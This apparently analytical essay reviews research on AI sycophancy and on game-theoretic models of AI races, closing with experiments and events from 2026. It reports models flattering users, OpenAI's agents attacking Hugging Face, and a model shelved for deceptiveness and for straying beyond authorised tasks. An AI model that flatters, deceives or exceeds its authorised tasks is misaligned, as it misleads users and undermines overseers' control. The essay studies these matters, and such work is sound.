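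In all these experiments, the researchers gave the AI its instructions. The believers had agreed to talk to it, but they hadn't asked it to prove them wrong. An instruction-following AI follows its principal's instructions, and the principal may not want to be proved wrong. Few of the believers had money or power at stake, unlike an executive with a product to release.

Experiments show that people prefer AI that flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering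 AI more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics such as gun control with chatbots. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones did the reverse. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were very biased. If users can't recognize flattery, they may not get an unbiased adviser even when they ask for one.

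One commenter on Herd's proposal for instruction-following AGI argued that people who lack the wisdom to seek hard truths won't gain it by telling an AI to be honest. The problem is worst for questions that can't be settled quickly, such as whether a safety method will work on a much more capable system. Users may reward pleasing answers during training, which teaches the AI to present those answers as the truth. If the AI gives an unwelcome answer anyway, people can decide that AI isn't reliable on that sort of question. A company that sells honest advice may also lose customers to one that sells reassurance.

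The first of these problems has already occurred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model was too flattering, and said the company had given too much weight to users' ratings of its replies. Better training methods could help with this, as the commenter accepted, but they wouldn't stop people from rejecting advice or buying a more agreeable product.

Herd replied that the people in charge of the first AGIs will probably be more capable than the average user, and that an AGI's wisdom will grow with its abilities. The first point is only partly reassuring, because experienced lawyers and people with strong numerical skills can still reach self-serving conclusions. Senior people also tend to have more at stake.

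The experiments on wilful ignorance provide a better reply to the commenter. Many people who avoid the truth will act on it if they learn it anyway, so an AI could do some good without making anyone wiser. It could show each plan's likely effects on other people by default, so a principal would have to switch the display off to remain ignorant. Switching it off would leave a record, and "nobody told me" would no longer be an excuse. However, the owner of an AI can get rid of the information, which participants in the experiments can't do once they have been shown it.

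How the AI presents the information may matter too. Vu suggests that moralising threatens people's self-image and may drive them to avoid information, though this needs more systematic testing. An adviser might do better to make the considerate option the default than to lecture. The lawsuit experiments suggest also asking people for the weaknesses in their plan, preferably before they have become attached to it. A company could also have its AI report serious warnings to the whole board, which would make it harder for one executive to hide them, but the directors would have to agree to this while they still expected good news.

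## Would better information slow or speed a race to build dangerous AI?

A board that takes bad news seriously may still continue with a risky product if it expects a competitor to do the same. Races matter for misuse because a company or government with an instruction-following AI can order it to design its successor as fast as possible, skip safety tests or sabotage a rival's project. If the successor then causes a catastrophe, the AI that built it did what its principal wanted. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a simple game between the United States and China in which sabotage is each country's best policy whatever the other does, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

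Better information could mean knowing more about one's rivals or about the danger. In models of AI races, either kind can slow a race or speed it up, depending on what the racers learn.

### Knowing how strong the rivals are

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

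Building a safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a safe AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Losing is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1, and a team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 1.0, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level of 0.29. The stronger team can prevent this only by cutting its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead. It then scores 1.3, which the weaker team could match only by giving up all precautions, and winning that way would be worthless. So the stronger team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

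If each team knew only its own capability, and knew that capabilities range from 0 to 2, the stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.75, leaving a 25% chance of disaster. Knowing the other team's capability does harm here because the teams are so close. If their capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4 and both teams knew this, the race would be completely safe, but if the stronger team knew only its own capability, the risk would be 10%.

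Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives these chances of disaster, again with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two completely ignorant teams are safe because neither gains by lowering its safety. Each has an even chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it also runs an extra 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

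Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. They thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when nobody knew how hard such an AI would be to build. Their result also depends on how hostile the teams are. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two teams have a 42% chance of disaster if they know everything and a 56% chance if each knows only its own capability.

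### When the better team can lose

The stronger team in the example has to cut its safety so far because the slightest lead guarantees victory. Real research depends partly on luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the race's decisiveness and e is about 2.718. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and is almost certain to win if *m* is 50.

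When decisiveness is very low, cutting corners achieves so little that states choose complete safety whatever they know. As decisiveness rises, the race usually becomes more dangerous, and at first secrecy is worse than openness. A state that knows only that its own capability is low may cut corners to catch up, even if its rival is equally weak or too far ahead to catch. If both capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less. States that are close still cut corners, but only a little, because a small lead doesn't settle the outcome.

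Openness becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, this happens when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6. The earlier result is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite. As in that result, states that don't even know their own capability are at least as safe as states that know only their own, and this holds at every level of decisiveness.

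Both effects have historical parallels. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated the size of their missile force, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

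Nobody can measure decisiveness directly. It is probably low while researchers are still unsure which approach will work, and higher once the path is clear and teams only have to follow it faster than their rivals. If so, publishing capabilities would make a race safer in its early years and more dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own, in a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum.

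### Knowing how dangerous the technology is

The teams in these models know exactly how much risk they are taking, but real leaders may have little idea. A simpler model shows what difference it could make if leaders learned the actual risk.

Suppose that two sides each decide whether to build a superintelligent AI or hold back, and that only the first such AI matters. Let *q* be the chance that it causes doom, meaning a catastrophe for both sides. Doom gives each side *D*, a large negative number. Without doom, the side that built the AI gets *W* and the other gets *L*. If both hold back, each gets 0.

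If only one side builds, its expected payoff is T = (1 − *q*)*W* + *qD*, and its rival's is S = (1 − *q*)*L* + *qD*. If both build, each is equally likely to be first, so each side's expected payoff is the average of T and S.

Mutual restraint is stable if neither side would gain by building alone, which means that T must be below 0. Writing |*D*| for the size of the loss from doom, this requires *q*|*D*| to be greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. Rearranging gives:

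*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|)

For example, let *W* = 1, *L* = −1 and *D* = −9, so that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The table gives one side's expected payoff below and above that threshold.

| What happens | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

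When the risk is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides build and each expects −0.45, although each would get 0 if neither built. Leaders who know the risk is exactly 5% will still race, so the race passes the full-information test.

At a 20% risk, the game is a stag hunt, because building alone now brings an expected loss of 1. If leaders believe the risk is 5% when the evidence points to 20%, a good forecast could turn their dilemma into a problem of trust. They also need less trust as the danger grows. A side should hold back if it is more than 90% sure its rival will too when *q* is 11%, more than 44% sure when *q* is 20%, and more than 11% sure when *q* is 50%.

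But accurate information can also be reassuring. Suppose two governments are holding back because they put the risk at 20%, and researchers then prove that it is only 5%. Each government now wants to build regardless of what the other does, and each ends up with a payoff of −0.45 instead of 0. The same would happen if a technical advance reduced the risk from 20% to 5%. Safety research could therefore leave both sides worse off if it reduced the risk only enough to make them race.

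The threshold also depends on what leaders want. It is 50% for a leader who thinks winning would be as good as doom would be bad, and 1% for one who thinks doom would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good. Two leaders who agree on every fact about AI could therefore make opposite choices.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon find a similar boundary in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, 2025). In their model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses whether to go at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than one half, of being first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*,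 and mutual restraint is stable if it is less.

Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and *x* is 30%. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the shared loss is 10, both countries accelerate, but if they learn that it is 25, they can both keep to the normal pace.

News that AGI is close may also lead two countries to abandon restraint that had suited them both. In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it through a series of rounds, earning some income from ordinary AI until AGI appears. With a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 6 if AGI arrives. If there is a 90% chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. If that chance is only 50%, restraint has to earn at least 6 more per round.

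Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They start from two assumptions made by supporters of an American race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a rival that saw such a weapon coming might attack before the weapon was ready. An AI that could defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if nobody could control it, and if its owners did control it, they could use it to overthrow their own country's democracy. These dangers grow with the military advantage that motivates the race.

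In the simple model, this argument implies a higher *q* and a lower *W*. A state that wants only to be safe gains almost nothing from winning if its rival would have held back, so its threshold is close to zero. Much of the conclusion therefore follows from what Katzke and Futerman assume states want. A government that wants to dominate others could have a much higher threshold. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the payoffs that make the race look like a prisoner's dilemma, and adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

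Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers a decisive Chinese advantage as bad as extinction. It builds because 10% is less than 20%. Learning more about the technology would change this decision only if the estimated risk rose above 20%. Evidence that China was very unlikely to build superintelligence would also change it.

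### Once a rival is already building

Trust matters because danger restrains a side much less when it expects its rival to build anyway. In the simple model, a side that builds against a building rival expects the average of T and S, and a side that holds back expects S. The difference is half of T − S:

½(1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)

*D* cancels out because doom is equally likely and equally bad whichever side is first. In the example, a side whose rival is building gains 0.95 by building too if *q* is 5%, and 0.80 if *q* is 20%. These gains would be the same if doom were a thousand times worse, and would fall to zero only if doom were certain.

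*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a theory of AI races on this cancellation. Suppose deploying an AGI costs $10 billion and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the side that deploys it wins $25 billion and the other side gets nothing, but if it isn't, each side loses $100 billion. Deploying first is then worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −$10 billion, and letting the rival deploy is worth −$20 billion. Each side would therefore rather deploy first, even though it expects to lose money.

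At these odds, going first is better than going second whenever the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deploying is profitable only if the prize is worth more than $37.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the catastrophe would cost each side $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, the upper figure rises to $262.5 billion and the lower figure stays the same. So a warning that the catastrophe would be ten times worse wouldn't slow the race, though more of the racers would expect to lose by it. Warning that a catastrophe is more likely has some effect, since at a 50% chance of safety the lower figure rises to $20 billion.

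Tan's calculation compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy, and leaves out the possibility that nobody does. If holding back meant no AGI, it would be worth $0, and neither side would choose to lose $10 billion by deploying. Tan says that RAND's model describes the period before a race, when countries can still choose to cooperate, while the suicide region appears once a race is under way. But the same cancellation occurs in RAND's model. A country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so accelerating gains it 16 in the example whether *c* is 10 or 25. The incentives are the same in both models, but the models differ in what a country can expect its rival to do.

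A rival already racing might also stop if it saw the other side stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing until each chooses to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm wants to continue if, for example, the next step would raise profits by 5% and carry a 2% risk. Eventually the risk exceeds the gain, and each firm would then prefer to stop if the other did.

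If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the race never goes beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to go on alone. The size of the catastrophe matters again, because stopping changes what the rival does.

If a firm stops and its rival is slow to find out, the firm falls behind while the rival keeps increasing the danger to both. If detection is slow enough, the firms may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it could have seen the other stop. They always race to disaster if each thinks its rival is very likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is high, two rational firms will very probably stop.

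However, faster detection isn't always better. If trust is moderate, it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first, because a firm then loses less by waiting. This can prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible. Stopping first becomes attractive again only when detection is faster still. The model also assumes that a firm can never restart after stopping, which makes a stop much more reassuring than a real company's announcement of a pause.

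Tan expects monitoring to have mixed effects too. A country that can see its rival is years behind has time to be careful, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

Another way to weaken the incentive is to reduce the difference between *W* and *L*. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model by Armstrong and colleagues a promise that the winner will give part of its prize to good causes. Suppose the teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3 agree that the winner must give away half the prize, and each values the donated half at 60% of what it would be worth to keep. Losing is then less bad, so the stronger team's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.32 and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 68%. This happens because the teams gain less from winning, without any change in what they know. They would still have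 to trust the winner of a race for superintelligence to keep its promise.

### Unequal rivals and more than one AI

Most of these calculations assume that the two sides agree about the danger. Suppose one government puts *q* at 5% and the other puts it at 20%, and each knows what the other thinks. The first will build whatever the second does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it knows the first won't, so it builds too. In this model, convincing one government of the danger doesn't change what either does until the other is convinced as well.

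Each side may also think its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In Tan's example, suppose each side gives its own AGI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival deploy means an expected loss of $30 billion. Deploying first means an expected loss of $10 billion from catastrophe plus the $10 billion cost, so it is better even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan calls this added incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI could be in the greatest hurry to build it.

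When two sides each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. An independent comparison that both trusted could remove the mistaken side's reason for hurrying, but a side that really was safer would still have a good reason to go first.

More players make restraint harder. If a country has one rival that is 90% likely to hold back, it may risk holding back too. If it has ten such rivals, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 35%. Tan points out that as long as someone is going to build anyway, the harm from a shared catastrophe still cancels out of a country's decision, however many players there are.

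A rival that is far behind may not be able to build dangerous AI, which gives the leader more freedom. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is not very capable won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country far enough ahead may pause on its own if it fears a catastrophe.

In the simple model, suppose *q* is 20% and the laggard has only a 25% chance of ever building a superintelligence if the leader pauses. The leader then expects 0.25 × −2.60, or −0.65, from pausing and about −1 from building, so it pauses even without an agreement. But if it overestimates the laggard's chance as 50%, it expects −1.30 from pausing and makes the disastrous decision to build.

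A country that breaks an agreement can't be sure of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates how confident of winning it would have to be before cheating made sense. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and defeat and doom are both worth 0, then with a 10% chance of doom it would need about a 74% chance of winning. Overconfident leaders might cheat when their true odds were much worse.

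Finally, the simple model assumes that only the first superintelligence can cause doom. That would be reasonable if its owner could prevent all others, but each one built may bring a separate danger. If each has a 20% chance of causing doom, two have a 36% chance. In the example, if the rival builds, building is then worth −3.24 and holding back −2.60. Above a risk of about 11% per AI, each side does best by staying out whatever its rival does, so two well-informed rivals would not need to trust each other.

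Emery-Xu and colleagues get the opposite result when the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, because states in their model can choose how careful to be but can't stay out of the race. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer.

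## Do AI developers and governments race because they misjudge the danger?

Payoff models show what well-informed rivals would do, but real people may race because they underestimate the danger. Researchers can test this by telling people exactly how dangerous a race is and seeing whether they slow down.

### A race with known odds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) describes an online race between pairs of people who each ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100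 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that differed between groups. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players had to pass a test on the rules, and the screen showed them their current risk.

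Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's choice among six gambles in an earlier task to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. The main analysis included 338 participants.

The players did not necessarily ignore the danger. The table gives the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round, based on the game's expected length of nine rounds.

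| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the 60% and 90% levels, the game is a stag hunt, in which two careful players do far better than two reckless ones. But players could also mix careful and reckless choices. Against an opponent who is always careful, a player who chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds wins the race by half a step. Even at the 90% level, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

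The opponent can reply with an Unsafe choice, and each player may then keep choosing Unsafe in response to the other. At the 90% level, a winner who has chosen Unsafe in five rounds out of nine has a 50% chance of losing everything, but still expects about 57 units, while the loser gets at most 15. People who understood the odds perfectly could therefore have raced much as these players did, but so could people who ignored the odds. The experiment therefore can't show whether the players were trapped by the incentives or careless about the risk.

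Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to copy their opponent's last choice. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In another, which allowed for differences between pairs, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead were significantly more careful in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe.

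After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. This group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, which may mean that people do respond to a large enough difference in danger. However, 69% of the group came from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the other two groups, and the difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in analyses that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

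Every player had a rival, so nobody knows how the same people would have behaved without one. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas in an AI catastrophe one company's recklessness would endanger everyone. People might be more careful if they were risking other people's lives, or less careful because holding back would not protect them from a reckless rival.

### AI models in the same race

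In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (August 2026) had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4-nano was close to that at 54%. GPT-5-nano (17%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and Claude Opus 5 (33%) chose it less often, while the three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%). People differed from one another much more than runs of any one model did.

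A model's play could also depend heavily on how the prompt described its company's executive. When GPT-5-nano was leading a race with three to five players, it chose Unsafe 6% of the time if the executive was cautious and 63% if the executive liked to gamble. A principal who asks such a model whether to take a risk may get an answer that reflects their own attitude to risk.

Giving a model better information did not make it play more safely. In one test, the prompt included a card showing how each choice would affect the model's payoff, progress and risk that round. Unsafe play rose from 52% to 61%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and average earnings hardly changed.

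The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to mean much. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. They describe all their findings as exploratory.

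### Leaders who warn about AI and keep building it

The people who run AI companies can't measure the risk directly, but many of them say it is serious. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three have continued to build more powerful models.

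In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the American government to help develop tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, though The Decoder points out that it did not ask for a pause. It says every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*).

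On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits, and would let the government block training or releases. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which summarises an Axios column. That column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

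### Why don't they just stop?

AI developers and governments may race even if they judge the danger correctly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that slows down alone risks defeat. But the letter fits a stag hunt just as well, because its signatories say only that nobody can slow down *alone*. In a stag hunt, reliable evidence that the others were slowing down would be enough to persuade each of them to do the same, whereas a prisoner's dilemma would also require penalties for those who kept racing.

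Another possibility is that each leader trusts their own company more than its rivals. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Someone who believes this and thinks their own company is unusually careful has a reason to build even if the overall danger is high. Tan's "saviour premium" is the same incentive.

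The history of the industry fits this explanation. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to build powerful AI first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly to put more emphasis on safety. Each time, people who wanted a safer developer added a competitor to the race, though at most one of the competitors can be the safest.

They may also profit from building. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules for the industry's benefit. If audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would barely notice, but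 a start-up with $30 million might have to close.

Support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind doesn't refute this charge, because all the large companies would benefit if regulation kept new ones out. But a compulsory wait between models would hurt the fastest-moving company most. A rule can also be good for both the public and the company that proposes it, so a selfish motive wouldn't show that the company invented the danger.

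Requests for regulation are weak evidence about motives, because companies risk little by making them if the rules are unlikely to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic. According to the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, nobody seems willing to slow the race. The things companies give up voluntarily are better evidence of their motives.

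### How much do people disagree about the danger?

The best evidence that somebody is misjudging the danger is how widely informed people disagree about it. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers for the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%. In the simple race model's example, the threshold for deciding whether to race against a rival who is holding back is 10%. The researchers' answers fall on both sides of it, so even those who agreed on the model's payoffs would have disagreed about whether to race.

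More recent events may have narrowed the disagreement but haven't ended it. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported a split over the September call for a slowdown, and The Decoder notes that even the signatories of the July letter disagree with each other.

But the people building AI don't necessarily underestimate the danger. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, and Anthropic has kept building. Ignorance of the danger can't explain that, though Anthropic's overconfidence in its ability to build AI safely might. Finnveden expected rivals to find a way to stop once they all saw a high enough risk, but they clearly don't all see one yet.

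President Trump's public statements about AI have changed quickly. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

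The danger can't have changed that much in two months. Trump's view of it may not be firmly based on evidence, in which case good advice might make a large difference. Or he may have been saying different things to different audiences while his private view hardly changed. Either way, his remark about China is a reason for caution, because a president who became convinced of the danger could still refuse to slow down before China did.

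### Companies that have slowed down

Some AI companies have slowed down alone, so the race is not an inescapable trap. Altman said that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, Axios reports. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, without any promise that its rivals would wait. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

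These decisions were partly in OpenAI's own interest, since customers don't want a model that deceives them and another attack could have been very expensive. The delay was also short. OpenAI kept working on other models after shelving this one, and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. So the case shows that a company can accept a delay of a few weeks, but not that it would give up its place in the race.

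Anthropic's conduct suggests roughly how long a company will wait when its competitors don't have to. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company already applies a 14-day version of Amodei's "speed limit" to itself. Amodei wants the law to make every company wait four to six times as long. This gap is what one would expect if Anthropic wants to go more slowly but fears being overtaken. If it had a two-month lead over the next company, it would still be ahead after waiting two weeks, but not after waiting three months.

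Rival companies have also made promises together, signing a voluntary accord on AI with the White House on 29 September. In December Reuters reported that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This is weak evidence that they could agree to slow down, because audits are a much smaller sacrifice than a delay and the deadline has not yet passed. But credible audits could help if the companies are in a stag hunt, where each would slow down if it expected the others to.

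Some state lawmakers want the companies to go further without waiting for Washington. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a framework immediately, saying that coordinated efforts to control the pace were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They assume the companies can escape the race by cooperating, but according to the July letter, the tools for doing so don't exist yet.

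### Uncertainty or competition?

Governments can misjudge each other as well as the technology. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of papers on this subject published by the RAND Corporation and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states don't know how advanced their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty. A faster race could therefore be safer, provided governments could follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Once AGI existed, it could also help leaders foresee how a rival would react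 to their plans.

This is an error explanation, but Kreps concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma. A state that reveals its progress may be at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an edge. The uncertainty would then persist because each side gains by hiding what it knows, and telling both governments that uncertainty is dangerous would not remove it.

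Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, thinks the competition itself is the danger because it rewards cutting corners. He points out that companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months, while by 2025 outside testers typically had only days or weeks. Better testing methods might explain some of this, but Brundage sees little sign that companies are fixing more of the known faults before release, as they would be if better methods explained all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did.

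Brundage also attributes the race partly to error. He believes that countries share an interest in escaping it but perceive that interest poorly. He wants common safety standards, ways to check that everyone follows them, and rewards and penalties.

Kreps and Brundage also disagreed about how much time was left. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Developments since then favour Brundage's timing. Axios reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026. A shorter timeline weakens the case for haste, because hurrying through a murky period that will be short anyway removes little uncertainty and leaves less time to make the technology safe.

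Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, stresses that governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. A state might attack a rival's data centres because it wrongly thought the rival was about to become unbeatable. Mueller also warns against assuming that China is determined to develop advanced AI first. It might be content to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case the United States would be hurrying partly because of a mistake. But he doubts that AI will prevent such mistakes, since major wars often begin when clever leaders with reasonably good information make poor decisions.

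Governments may also overestimate what they would gain by building AGI first. In the same collection, Fearon argues that AGI won't let a country escape nuclear retaliation. Even if AGI greatly improved missile defences, an enemy could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the country's cities. So the first state to build AGI could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon thinks the greater threat is that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

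If Fearon is right, correcting this belief could slow a race more than warning about a catastrophe would. In the simple race model, once a side expects its rival to build, its decision still depends on the gap between winning and losing but no longer on the size of the catastrophe.

Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military, because exaggeration might frighten a rival into attacking. But he expects AI companies to influence what people believe more than the government does, and they attract investment by making AGI sound as powerful as possible.

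## Which problems between rivals can AI tools solve?

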